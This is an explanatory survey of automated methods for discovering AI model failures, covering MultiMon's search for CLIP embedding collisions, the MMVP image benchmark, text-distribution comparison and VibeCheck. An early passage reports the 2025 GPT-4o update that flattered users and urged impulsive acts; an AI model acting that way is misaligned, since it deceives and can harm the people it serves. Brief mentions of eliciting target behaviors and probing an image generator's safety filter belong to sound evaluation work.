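# Automated discovery of systematic failures and qualitative differences in model behavior

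## What automated behavior discovery does and when to use it

Automated behavior discovery methods use language models to search for the failures and habits of other AI models and describe them in ordinary sentences. The standard tool in AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed list of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which measures behaviors that somebody has already named. Discovery methods produce the name itself, such as "confuses few with many", along with examples that a person can check. Since 2022, researchers at UC Berkeley, later joined by colleagues at Stanford, MIT and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, have built a connected series of these tools.

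### Why fixed tests miss failures

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't stop the release. OpenAI's regular test sets gave generally good results, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and OpenAI relied on the favorable results from the test sets and the user trial.

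OpenAI's staff had worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o and discussed it for some time, but they had no test for it. Testers also had an impression that nobody had turned into something measurable.

Even when a benchmark score changes, it gives a developer little to act on. Dunlap (2026), in the Berkeley dissertation *So What's the Vibe?*, gives the example of a model whose accuracy drops from 75% to 72%. The developer cannot tell what changed, why, or how to fix it. Dunlap adds that people write benchmarks before deployment, so the questions drift away from what users ask, and that modern systems produce too much output for anyone to read by hand. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, point out that each new model fails in different places while the prompts and pass criteria stay the same.

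In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) used 5,001 real sessions of AI coding agents. A language model described what went wrong in the failed sessions, and clustering the descriptions gave 538 categories of failure. The exact count depends on how finely the clusters are split, but few teams would list several hundred categories in advance. Li and colleagues also devised a statistical rule for when to stop testing. The tester tracks an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure, and stops when that limit drops below a chosen level. For a level of 10%, with correct failure labels, this took 3,045 sessions on average.

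Discovery does not replace measurement, because the failure rate found during a search is a poor guide to how often a model fails on the questions people normally ask. ProbeLLM generates new questions with checkable answers from existing benchmark questions, returning more often to areas where the model has already failed. Starting from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it produced questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong 68% of the time. That figure mostly reflects how well the search works. To estimate how often the model errs in normal use, an evaluator has to measure each discovered pattern on ordinary inputs.

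### The basic terms

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants to know how its customer service chatbot misbehaves. The chatbot is the *target model*, the model under study.

Suppose a customer asks to return opened headphones and the chatbot agrees, although the shop's policy forbids it. That is an *individual failure*. A *systematic failure* is a pattern, described in words, from which someone could produce new cases, such as "accepts whatever the customer claims the policy is". Huang and colleagues usefully specify that a pattern should capture how the model fails, so "questions about headphones" is not enough because it only gives the topic.

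An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text or an image. "Where is my parcel?" and "My package hasn't come" should get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 divided by 25, or 0.96.

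If "cancel my order" and "don't cancel my order" get nearly the same embedding, a system that works only from the embedding will treat the two customers alike, and at least one of them will get the wrong result. This is called *erroneous agreement*. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a tool built for image generators that searches for erroneous agreement.

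Now the owner gives another language model, the *proposer*, twenty bad conversations and asks what they have in common. Its answer may be wrong, or true only of those twenty, so a separate model, the *judge*, reads several hundred other conversations and decides whether the description fits each one. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses both roles to compare two chatbots on axes, called *vibes*, such as formal to friendly.

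A *rubric* is the written question that the judge applies, such as "Does the reply promise a refund that the policy excludes?" If the owner is already worried about a particular behavior, the task becomes *elicitation*, which means searching for customer messages that make the chatbot show it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train a language model, the *investigator model*, to write such messages. For one of their rubrics, the investigator must find a prompt that gets the target model to say that veins appear blue "due to deoxygenated blood", a popular misconception.

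### Choosing among the three tasks

An evaluator can usually choose a method by looking at what is already on the desk.

| Question | What the evaluator must supply | What comes back | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does this system fail? | A corpus, meaning a large collection of texts, and an embedding model that the system relies on | Descriptions of failure patterns, and new failing inputs for each | MultiMon (Tong and colleagues) |
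| How do these two models differ? | Both models' outputs for the same prompts, ideally with users' preferences | Axes of difference, with a score for each | VibeCheck (Dunlap and colleagues) |
| Can anyone get this model to do X? | A statement of X, as an exact text or a rubric | Prompts that produce X | Investigator models (Li and colleagues) |

A team replacing one chatbot with another already has paired outputs, or can generate them in an afternoon, and can compare them without knowing in advance what differences to look for. Many of the traits that matter, such as tone, length and readiness to lecture, have no right answer, so a correctness test doesn't measure them. However, comparing pairs doesn't reveal faults that both models share.

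A corpus suits a team with a single system and no obvious point of comparison. As a control, Tong and colleagues asked strong language models to predict where a system would fail without giving them examples from the corpus, and the models named only 2 of the 14 systematic failures that MultiMon found.

Elicitation requires the most from the evaluator, who has to specify a behavior before the method can search for prompts that produce it. A successful prompt proves that the target model is capable of the behavior, which may be all that a safety team wants to know, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it. To measure only how often a known behavior occurs on known inputs, an ordinary benchmark takes fewer resources than any of the three methods.

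### Proposing from a few examples, checking on many

MultiMon and VibeCheck both use a two-step method that two earlier papers developed on plain text. First, a language model guesses a pattern from a handful of examples. The guess is unreliable, so a machine then checks it against more examples. Each check is easy, so the machine can do hundreds of them.

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding a short description that is true more often of texts in a second group than of texts in a first. GPT-3 proposes the descriptions. Because the groups overlap and an untypical text could mislead GPT-3, the researchers first train a classifier to tell the groups apart and use its confidence to pick out typical texts. They then give GPT-3 five texts from each group and have it complete a sentence that begins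 "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". They draw the texts from the most typical 5%, the most typical 20% and the whole of each group, with ten random draws at each level and two completions per draw, which gives 60 candidate descriptions.

A second model, the judge (which the paper calls the verifier), then tests each candidate description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each pile. It answers whether the text from the second pile fits the description better, then answers again with the two texts swapped. A yes followed by a no scores 1, a no followed by a yes scores 0, and the same answer both times scores one half, so an uninformative description averages about one half. The system keeps the five candidates with the highest averages.

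The researchers tested the system on 54 text-classification datasets, each with a human-written description of one class. They graded its output without knowing which version of the system had produced it, and counted a success if the best of its five descriptions matched the human one or came close.

| Version of the system | Successes out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3 (13 billion parameters), no checking | 4 (7%) |
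| The same, with checking | 17 (31%) |
| The same, with checking and extra training as a proposer | 33 (61%) |
| Larger GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), with checking and extra training | 41 (76%) |

Adding a checking step alone quadrupled the yield from the same proposer. Best-of-five is a generous standard, though, because a user without the human answer has to work out which of the five answers to believe.

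The more telling cases are those where the human description was wrong. Several research groups had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can separate subjective from objective sentences. The system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the other as quotes from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the dataset and confirmed that the sentences came from those two sources. In a dataset of spam messages, the system reported that spam contained more hyperlinks. To see whether this mattered, the researchers gave a spam filter trained on the dataset ten of their own work messages with links in them. The filter marked all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed. This kind of follow-up test is worth copying because it can show that a pattern in the data has led to a fault in a model.

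Two corpora usually differ in many ways, most of which don't interest the person comparing them. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore also give the proposer a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs from patients' own reports. The system proposes and filters descriptions using half of each corpus, and people check the results on the other half. This guards against patterns that exist only in the texts the proposer read.

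They measure a description by its *validity*, which is the average certainty that it is true of a text in corpus A, minus the same average for corpus B. If "mentions feelings of paranoia" fits 30% of the reports on drug A and 10% of those on drug B, its validity is 0.2. In the filtering stage, a language model estimates the certainties, and the system drops any description whose difference is not statistically significant (a p-value above 0.001). Human raters supply the certainties in the final check.

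One test used 300 artificial problems, each with a decoy difference. In one problem, corpus A is mostly about sport and entirely in English, while corpus B is mostly about art and entirely in French. The goal asks about topic, so "is in English" counts as wrong even though it is true. With GPT-4 as proposer, the full system found the intended difference in 27% of the problems, compared with 15% without the goal, 8% without the checking step, and 5% without either. Both the goal and the checking step clearly improved the results, but the full system still failed on nearly three-quarters of the problems.

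The system returned 3,296 discoveries on real text. Human checking is expensive, so the researchers paid crowd workers about $1,500 to rate only 21 of them. Thirteen passed at a *false discovery rate* (the expected share of reported findings that are not real) of 10%. The researchers had chosen the 21 partly because they looked likely to pass, so the other 3,275 probably contain a higher share of false findings.

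The automatic scores also tended to be higher than the human scores. One discovery was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the parent airline. The language model estimated the validity of this discovery at 0.38, while people estimated it at 0.16. Of the five discoveries the paper discusses in detail, four had an automatic score more than double the human score. Some of that gap may come from scoring a description on the same half of the data that suggested it, and some from a lenient judge, but we can't tell from these numbers how much each contributed. The automatic scores ranked the discoveries in roughly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.71), so they are better for sorting candidates than for estimating the size of a difference.

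A valid description of how two corpora differ can still mislead readers about the cause. The system found that women mention children or family more often than men do when they write about happy moments. Zhong and colleagues caution that women might mention people of all kinds more often, in which case family has no special role. The same caution applies when the corpora are the outputs of two chatbots, because the method finds differences but doesn't explain them.

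Researchers still use the scheme, though they have moved on from the models it began with. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses it to look for unplanned changes in a model's behavior after someone modifies it.

### Who built the tools

Jacob Steinhardt, an associate professor of statistics and computer science at Berkeley, co-wrote all of this work: both text-difference papers and the papers on MultiMon, VibeCheck and investigator models. Ruiqi Zhong led the text-difference papers from Berkeley, with Dan Klein as another senior author. MultiMon also came entirely from Berkeley. VibeCheck came from a neighboring circle of vision and systems researchers. Its first author, Lisa Dunlap, wrote her dissertation under Joseph Gonzalez, with Trevor Darrell and Steinhardt on the committee. Xiang Lisa Li, Tatsunori Hashimoto and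 Percy Liang from Stanford worked on the investigator models, as did Neil Chowdhury and Sarah Schwettmann, who had posts at both MIT and Transluce.

Steinhardt and Schwettmann founded Transluce, which launched in October 2024 according to SCAI's biographical page *Jacob Steinhardt*. In their founding letter, they argue that studying AI systems by hand takes too much labor to keep up, and that trained AI agents should do much of the searching and explaining. They also argue that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the safety of their own products, so Transluce promised to release its tools as open source for outsiders to test. Outside tests would also help show how well the tools work, since most published figures on this come from the people who built them.

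## Finding failures of image generators from colliding text embeddings

In a typical image generator, a text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, and a second, much slower model, the decoder, turns the embedding into a picture. Many systems available in 2023 used the same text encoder, which came from CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP's text encoder and image encoder on captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings.

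MultiMon looks for erroneous agreement in the generator's first stage, where the text encoder gives nearly the same embedding to texts with different meanings. If CLIP does this for "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", the decoder will probably draw similar shelves for both. Tong and colleagues could therefore search for failures by comparing text embeddings, without generating any images.

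### Comparing texts instead of pictures

Some of the systems they tested took more than a minute to produce one output. MS-COCO, one of their two corpora, supplied 616,767 photo captions. At a minute per picture, a single machine would need 428 days to generate one picture per caption, and someone would then have to look at them all. An embedding takes far less computation, and comparing two captions by their embeddings takes only a little arithmetic. The comparison has to be fast because the captions form about 190 billion pairs.

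When comparing embeddings, testers also don't have to decide what the correct image looks like, as they would in an ordinary test of an image generator. They only need to know that two captions mean different things.

A collision doesn't show which of the two pictures is wrong, and one of them has to be wrong only if the decoder has no information except the embedding. If the decoder can exploit a small remaining difference between the two embeddings, both pictures may be right.

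### One pair through the three steps

Tong and colleagues call their steps scraping, categorizing and generating. They give the two bookshelf captions as an example of MultiMon's output. We can follow this pair from the first step if we assume that both captions also appear in the corpus.

**Scraping.** MultiMon computes the similarity of each pair of captions twice, once with CLIP and once with DistilRoBERTa, a text-only reference model that stands in for a reader who can tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. It discards every pair whose DistilRoBERTa similarity is above 0.7, then keeps the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

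| Pair of captions | CLIP similarity | Reference similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a shelf with a few books / a shelf with many books | 0.96 | 0.65 | Kept, if it ranks in the top 150 |
| a shelf with many books / a shelf full of books | 0.97 | 0.91 | Discarded as a paraphrase |
| a shelf with many books / a dog on a beach | 0.45 | 0.08 | Passes the reference test but ranks far too low |

Without the reference model, paraphrases would fill the list, and paraphrases ought to have similar embeddings.

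**Categorizing.** The researchers put the 150 pairs into a prompt for a proposer, which was GPT-4 in most experiments. They explained that an embedding model encodes the two texts in each pair very similarly although they convey different ideas, and asked what general failures the pairs reveal. They wanted failures specific enough that someone could reliably produce new examples, and differences that would matter in a picture. From the bookshelves and similar pairs, such as tables with a few cups and with many cups, GPT-4 listed "quantifiers" as a failure. It wrote that the model may not distinguish "few", "some" and "many", so pictures may contain the wrong number of objects. Because the answers vary between runs, the researchers asked three times and merged the lists.

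**Generating.** GPT-4 then uses the description to write 82 new pairs in two batches of 41, the most it would produce in one reply. For quantifiers, it wrote pairs such as "A bowl with many apples" and "A bowl with few apples". MultiMon computes the CLIP similarity of each new pair and counts the pair as a success if the similarity is above 0.88. A description's success rate is the share of its 82 pairs that succeed, which was 98.7% for quantifiers.

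This last step serves the same purpose as the judge in the text-difference papers, because a description that happened to fit only the 150 scraped pairs would produce few new collisions. However, the step confirms only that CLIP treats the two new texts alike. MultiMon does not apply the reference model again to confirm that their meanings differ, so "A nice house" and "A lovely house" would count as a success, although one picture could fit both.

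### What MultiMon found in CLIP

Using GPT-4 as the proposer, Tong and colleagues found 14 systematic failures from two corpora, MS-COCO and SNLI. SNLI is a collection of short sentences that researchers use to test whether a model can tell when one sentence follows from another. Nine of the 14 failures appear here with pairs that GPT-4 wrote.

| Pattern | Example of a new pair | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
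| Quantifiers | A park with some people / with many people | 98.7% |
| Time of an event | A child opening a birthday present / about to open a birthday present | 96.2% |
| Who does what to whom | A spider catching a fly / A fly catching a spider | 91.5% |
| Absence of an object | A sky with clouds / without clouds | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | A cat sitting on top of a car / underneath a car | 89.6% |
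| Subtle differences | A slightly annoyed person / A furious person | 86.6% |
| Numbers | Two children playing soccer / Four children playing soccer | 72.0% |
| Intensity | A light rain / A heavy downpour on the street | 62.5% |
| Action or state | A car driving down the road / parked on the side of the road | 41.5% |

Negation had the highest rate, producing collisions in 100% of pairs. Near-synonyms reached 65.9%, the identity of the subject (man or woman, adult or child) 62.2%, attributes such as color 35.3%, and words with two meanings 1.2%, which is one pair out of 82. The 14 patterns are the ones GPT-4 suggested, including some that rarely produced collisions. Eleven of them did so at least half the time. (The paper's introduction gives 12, but its table of rates shows 11.) Near-synonyms are an odd fit for a list of failures, since two near-synonyms often call for the same picture.

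Researchers already knew about some of these failures. For example, earlier benchmarks had shown that CLIP tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words, so it gives "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat" similar embeddings. MultiMon found this failure without anyone suggesting it, which is a sign that the search works.

Tong and colleagues tried different language models as the proposer. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 found 11 systematic failures and GPT-3.5 found 8. GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 all identified the same five patterns at least once. On those five, the average success rate was 80.2% for GPT-4's descriptions, 83.3% for Claude's and 69.5% for GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 found more patterns than Claude but did not describe the shared ones better. The counts depend on how one matches descriptions from different models. For example, the paper lists a Claude description under "homonyms"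 that is really about metaphorical and abstract language.

They then kept GPT-4's descriptions and changed only the model that wrote the new pairs. None of the pairs GPT-3.5 wrote from the description of quantifiers passed, compared with 98.7% of GPT-4's. For the description of words with two meanings, 51.1% of Claude's pairs passed, compared with 1.2% of GPT-4's. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the pattern is false or that the model wrote poor examples of it, so an evaluator should have a second model write pairs before rejecting a pattern.

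Without seeing any scraped pairs, GPT-4 could name only two of the 14 patterns: words with two meanings (4.9% success rate) and subtle differences (53.7%). In 2023 this was good evidence that the list came from the scraped pairs and not from text about embedding models in GPT-4's training data. The same test would be harder to interpret with a current model, which may well have been trained on the MultiMon paper.

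The corpus also affected which failures were found. Only MS-COCO revealed the failure to distinguish the times of events, and only SNLI revealed the failure with numbers. Tong and colleagues suggest combining varied corpora, which seems right, although some of the difference could be luck, given only two corpora and a few runs of each model.

### Steering the search toward one application

A general list of CLIP's weaknesses may not help a team that cares about only one use, so Tong and colleagues steered MultiMon toward self-driving cars in two ways.

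In the first, they changed the scraping so that MultiMon kept only caption pairs whose difference GPT-3.5 labeled important for self-driving. GPT-4 then described five failures. New pairs for negation, for present and future events, and for spatial relations collided 100% of the time. In one of the spatial pairs, a car drives close behind a truck in the first text and keeps a safe distance from it in the second. Pairs that differed in degree, such as moving slowly and moving very slowly, collided 96.3% of the time. Pairs that differed in the kind of road user collided only 41.0% of the time, so CLIP could often distinguish a pedestrian crossing the street from a cyclist doing the same.

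The second way keeps the scraping the same and adds a sentence to the generation prompt saying that the examples should be relevant to self-driving. With the 14 original patterns, 74.6% of the new pairs collided and 95.0% were relevant. This version can produce pairs about subjects that the corpus doesn't contain. The researchers tried Pokémon Go, a game released after both corpora, and 66.9% of the pairs collided, including one pair in which a team was "dominating" a gym or "not dominating" it.

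An evaluator whose subject appears only rarely in the corpus should steer the scraping, which can reveal new patterns, rather than the generation, which only applies known patterns to a new subject. Readers should treat the relevance figures with some caution because GPT-3.5 produced them and, in the first method, had also chosen the pairs. The self-driving experiments tested only CLIP and the pictures and videos that generators made from its embeddings, not a car.

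### Do colliding prompts produce wrong pictures?

Everything so far is based on similarity scores. To test whether colliding prompts produce wrong pictures, Tong and colleagues took 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline. For each pair, they randomly picked one of four image generators (Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion) and used it to make a picture from each prompt, which gave 400 pictures.

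Two of the paper's authors labeled every picture without being told which system the pair of prompts came from. They saw one picture at a time with both prompts and decided whether it matched the first, the second or neither. They also noted whether the two prompts would call for the same picture. A pair counted as failed if at least one of its two pictures was matched to the wrong prompt or to neither.

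The failure rate was 80.0% for MultiMon and 20.5% for the baseline. The researchers pooled their two sets of labels, so these rates correspond to 160 and 41 failures out of 200 judgments of pairs. A pair fails if at least one of its two pictures is wrong, so between 40% and 80% of individual pictures are wrong for MultiMon, and roughly 10% to 20% for the baseline. A true collision, where the generator draws the same thing twice, would usually make only one of the two pictures wrong.

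The baseline skips MultiMon's first step and starts from random pairs of MS-COCO captions instead of colliding ones. GPT-4 then looks for patterns and writes new pairs as before. One pair it wrote was "a woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "a beautiful landscape painting on a wall". The baseline controls for the possibility that image generators fail on anything GPT-4 writes, or that the labelers were strict. The gap of about 60 points comes from starting with colliding captions.

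Some of the gap may have causes other than worse pictures. MultiMon's pairs tend to differ in one small respect, so a picture has to be precise to match one prompt and not the other. A mediocre picture of a woman painting would still be easy to assign to the right landscape prompt. The labelers could probably also guess where many pairs came from, since a "few" and "many" pair looks very different from two loosely related captions. They also judged that about 9% of MultiMon's prompt pairs called for visually identical pictures. Even if all of those pairs had counted as failures, removing them would only lower the rate from 80% to about 78%.

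The researchers used the same pictures to choose the 0.88 threshold. They grouped the pairs by CLIP similarity and plotted each group's failure rate. The rate rose more or less steadily with similarity and jumped at about 0.88. They set the threshold at this jump, where around 65% of the examples were failures.

A "success" in the earlier tables is therefore a prediction that the pictures will probably be wrong. Near the threshold, that prediction is wrong about a third of the time. Tong and colleagues warn that the threshold depends on the model, because a decoder can in principle use any difference that remains between two embeddings. An evaluator with another encoder or a newer generator needs to label a few hundred pictures to find a new threshold. If the failure rate does not rise with similarity, the method does not suit that system.

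Tong and colleagues also ran some of MultiMon's prompts through other kinds of generators. A text-to-3D system put eight chairs around a table instead of four, and a text-to-video system given the prompt "a wind turbine at rest" showed the turbine turning. A still picture of a turbine can look the same whether or not it is moving, so what counts as a different meaning depends on the medium. The prompts also caused errors in some generators with other text encoders. In a separate test, the researchers showed that an evaluator can use MultiMon's findings to uncover weaknesses in a commercial image generator's safety filter, and they sent the company their results before publishing.

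Fixing such failures is harder than finding them. A better version of CLIP would not fix the systems already built on the old one, because their developers would have to retrain most of the decoders on the new embeddings. Products that share a component also share its mistakes, so Tong and colleagues argue that developers should test widely reused components more rigorously.

### What the choices let through and what they hide

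MultiMon needs few settings, but each of them affects what an evaluator gets to see.

The search can only find confusions between captions that are in the corpus. If no two captions differ only in whether a door is locked, for example, it will miss that confusion. A larger corpus helps a lot because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of captions. Tong and colleagues counted 33,922 erroneous agreements in SNLI and 2,131,440 in MS-COCO, which has about four times as many texts. A company that runs an image generator has a better corpus than either, since it can use the prompts its users type. The researchers give this as a reason to expect MultiMon to help defenders more than attackers, who have only public text.

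GPT-4's prompt had room for only 150 of those two million pairs, and it was filled with the most similar ones. If one kind of confusion produces the highest similarities, its pairs can take up most of the prompt, and a pattern whose pairs typically score 0.90 might never be included. Sampling pairs from different levels of similarity, or clustering them first, would be a simple remedy, but the paper doesn't test either.

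MultiMon uses a language model, DistilRoBERTa, as its reference for whether two inputs differ in meaning, so that model's errors affect which pairs it keeps. DistilRoBERTa belongs to the same family as BERT, an older model that earlier research had found to be poor at negation. If CLIP and DistilRoBERTa both give a high similarity to two inputs with different meanings, MultiMon discards the pair as a paraphrase. It can also keep a harmless pair if DistilRoBERTa gives a low similarity to two inputs that mean the same thing.

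Tong and colleagues set the threshold as low as 0.7 to keep paraphrases out, and they acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings score higher. The two bookshelf descriptions differ by a single word, so their actual reference similarity could easily be above 0.7, in which case scraping would miss them. MultiMon can still write such a pair in its last step if GPT-4 has learned the pattern from other examples. A low threshold is sensible for learning the kinds of failure, but bad for estimating how common collisions are.

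MultiMon also misses failures that cause no collision, whatever settings are used. A generator may draw hands with six fingers regardless of the prompt. Its decoder may ignore a detail that the encoder represented correctly. It may draw every surgeon as a man, which is a fault in the range of its pictures even if each one fits its prompt. In each case, the embeddings can be distinct and the output still bad. Finding these failures requires generating pictures and looking at them, so MultiMon can't show that a generator is free of faults, even if it finds none.

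### The same search applied to images

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to image embeddings instead of text embeddings. Shengbang Tong, who co-led the MultiMon paper, also led this work. It targeted chatbots that accept images. Most of the open-source ones read images through CLIP's image encoder, so if CLIP gives two visibly different photographs nearly the same embedding, a chatbot that uses it may not be able to tell them apart.

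The researchers took photographs from two large image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, and kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under a reference model, DINOv2. The paper calls these *CLIP-blind pairs*. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, and earlier work had found that such models capture more visual detail.

The researchers then examined the pairs by hand, worked out what CLIP had overlooked, and wrote plain questions about it, each with two possible answers, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs of images and 300 questions. GPT-4 sorted the difficulties in the questions into nine patterns: orientation, the presence of a feature, the state of an object, counting, position, color, physical structure, text, and viewpoint. Several of these match what MultiMon had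 found in CLIP's text encoder.

The later benchmark *LazyBench*, introduced in *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024), uses image pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99. The upper limit makes obvious differences easier to find. People, rather than the reference model DINOv2, judge whether the images look different. They make fewer mistakes, but they can't inspect billions of pairs.

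MMVP gives a point only when a model answers both questions of a pair correctly, because a model that can't distinguish the two photographs could still get half the individual questions right. For example, if it answers "left" both times when asked which way the dog faces, it scores 50% by questions but 0% by pairs. Random guessing would average 50% by questions and 25% by pairs.

This explains why every model except GPT-4V and Google's Gemini scored below 25% in the original tests. A model that gives the same answer to both pictures does worse than chance. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, happened to produce a nearly pure case of this when they forced a model called LVR-7B to answer using only its internal summary of the image. It got 50.0% of the questions right and 0.7% of the pairs.

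### Is the image encoder to blame?

*Eyes Wide Shut?* argues from several kinds of evidence that the chatbots' mistakes come from CLIP. Swapping the two answer options changed GPT-4V's score only from 38.7% to 40.3%, and relabeling them changed it to 37.3%. These small changes rule out a habit of picking the first option, but little else.

The researchers also compared CLIP's scores with each chatbot's across the nine patterns. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, two open-source models that use CLIP. These results fit the argument, but they also fit the simpler idea that orientation is hard for every model. Google's Bard, whose image encoder was not public, had a correlation of 0.79, higher than InstructBLIP's. GPT-4V's was 0.31. With only nine patterns, these figures are imprecise.

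Changing the encoder is a better test. When the researchers interleaved CLIP's features with DINOv2's in LLaVA, an earlier version of LLaVA-1.5, its score on MMVP rose from 5.5% to 16.7% of pairs, with no harm to its ability to follow instructions. Increasing the image resolution alone raised the score only to 6.0%. In LLaVA-1.5, interleaving raised the score much less, from 24.7% to 28.0%.

The researchers had also used DINOv2 to select MMVP's image pairs, which DINOv2 can tell apart and CLIP can't, so adding DINOv2 ought to help more on this benchmark than elsewhere. They partly addressed this concern by testing MAE, another vision-only model, which they hadn't used to select the pairs. Adding MAE raised LLaVA-1.5's score to 27.3%, nearly as much as adding DINOv2 did.

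Making CLIP larger did not fix most of these failures. The researchers tested ten CLIP-type models on a simplified benchmark where a model must match two pictures with two short descriptions. The original CLIP got 19.3% of these pairs right. The best of the ten got 39.3%, and a model with about twelve times as many parameters as the original got 33.3%. Of the patterns tested, only color and the state of an object clearly improved with scale. Each pattern had only 15 pairs, so one pair moves a pattern's score by nearly seven points, but the overall results are fairly consistent.

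The most serious objection is that a collision may not mean lost information. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with chatbots that use the same image encoder with its weights unchanged. They converted MMVP into a task of matching pictures with captions, on which CLIP got 14.0% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0%. On a test of whether one object is to the left or right of another, CLIP got 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. The encoder had evidently recorded which side the object was on, even though CLIP's similarity scores did not reflect it.

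The explanation is that CLIP's similarity score and LLaVA-1.5 use different outputs of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder produces one list of numbers for the whole image and 576 lists, called patch tokens, for small parts of it. The similarity score uses only the whole-image list, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch tokens. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the whole-image list, it scored 8.7% on one of the left-and-right tests, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with the patch tokens.

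So erroneous agreement proves a failure only if the system behind the encoder receives nothing but the colliding embedding. If the system also receives more detailed representations, the collision only suggests a failure, and someone has to run the system to check. Both papers by Tong did this, MultiMon by labeling pictures and *Eyes Wide Shut?* by asking the chatbots questions, and those tests are stronger evidence than the similarity scores.

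### Scores on the image benchmark, then and now

Scores on MMVP are easy to misread because some publications report the share of questions answered correctly and others the share of pairs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* uses both. It reports that four human volunteers answered an average of 95.7% of *questions* correctly, but it scores models by pairs. Someone who gets 95.7% of the questions right must get at least 91.4% of the pairs right, so humans still led GPT-4V by more than 50 percentage points on pairs.

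Park and colleagues published the latest scores in September 2026, and they give both measures.

| Who answered | Year of publication | Questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2024 | 95.7% | at least 91.4% (calculated) |
| GPT-4V | 2024 | not reported | 38.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2024 | not reported | 24.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2026 | 87.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2026 | 70.3% | 47.3% |
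| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 2026 | 52.3% | 20.7% |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 25% |

The best score in the table, measured by pairs, has doubled since GPT-4V. Comparing GPT-5's 87.7% directly with GPT-4V's 38.7% would overstate the progress. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so the best score today may be higher. The questions have been public since January 2024, and developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not.

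Progress has been uneven among smaller models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, beats the GPT-4V of 2023, but the newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scores below chance on pairs. It answers 52.3% of individual questions correctly, so it would get about 27% of pairs right if its mistakes were independent. It got 20.7%, which suggests that it often gives the same answer to both pictures. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 77%, almost exactly its actual score, but we can't tell from these two scores whether its remaining mistakes come from confusing the pictures or from ordinary slips.

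Stronger models still make mistakes on newer tests. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) gathers tasks that multimodal models tend to get wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on it ranged from 66% to 84% across three broad categories.

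## Describing how two chatbots' outputs differ

Two chatbots can both give acceptable answers and still leave different impressions. For example, when a user asked "If I was a mouse would we be on squeaking terms?", Meta's Llama-3-70B replied with mouse puns, while GPT-4 explained that it would find a way to communicate. VibeCheck turns such impressions into named axes, called vibes, and measures how consistently two models differ on each.

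### From paired answers to a list of axes

VibeCheck starts from a set of prompts and both models' answers to each. The two answers to a prompt mostly share a topic, which makes differences in manner easier to see. Pairing also helps people tell answers apart. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked frequent ChatGPT users to identify its answers in English. The users were right 90% of the time when they saw ChatGPT's answer beside a person's answer to the same question, and 81% of the time when they saw only one answer.

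In a typical round, Dunlap and colleagues draw 20 pairs of answers and show them to the proposer, GPT-4o, in four batches of five. They prompt it for axes that have clear low and high ends and that a person could apply reliably to a new pair. GPT-4o usually generates five to ten axes per batch, many of which repeat from one batch to the next.

To merge repeated axes, the system groups those with similar embeddings, and GPT-4o then removes near-duplicates and simplifies the wording. GPT-4o's instructions say, for example, that "emotional tone" and "empathy" should become one axis because both measure the emotional content of a text, and that "content quality" is a bad axis because it is unclear what counts as high quality. Up to ten axes go on to scoring.

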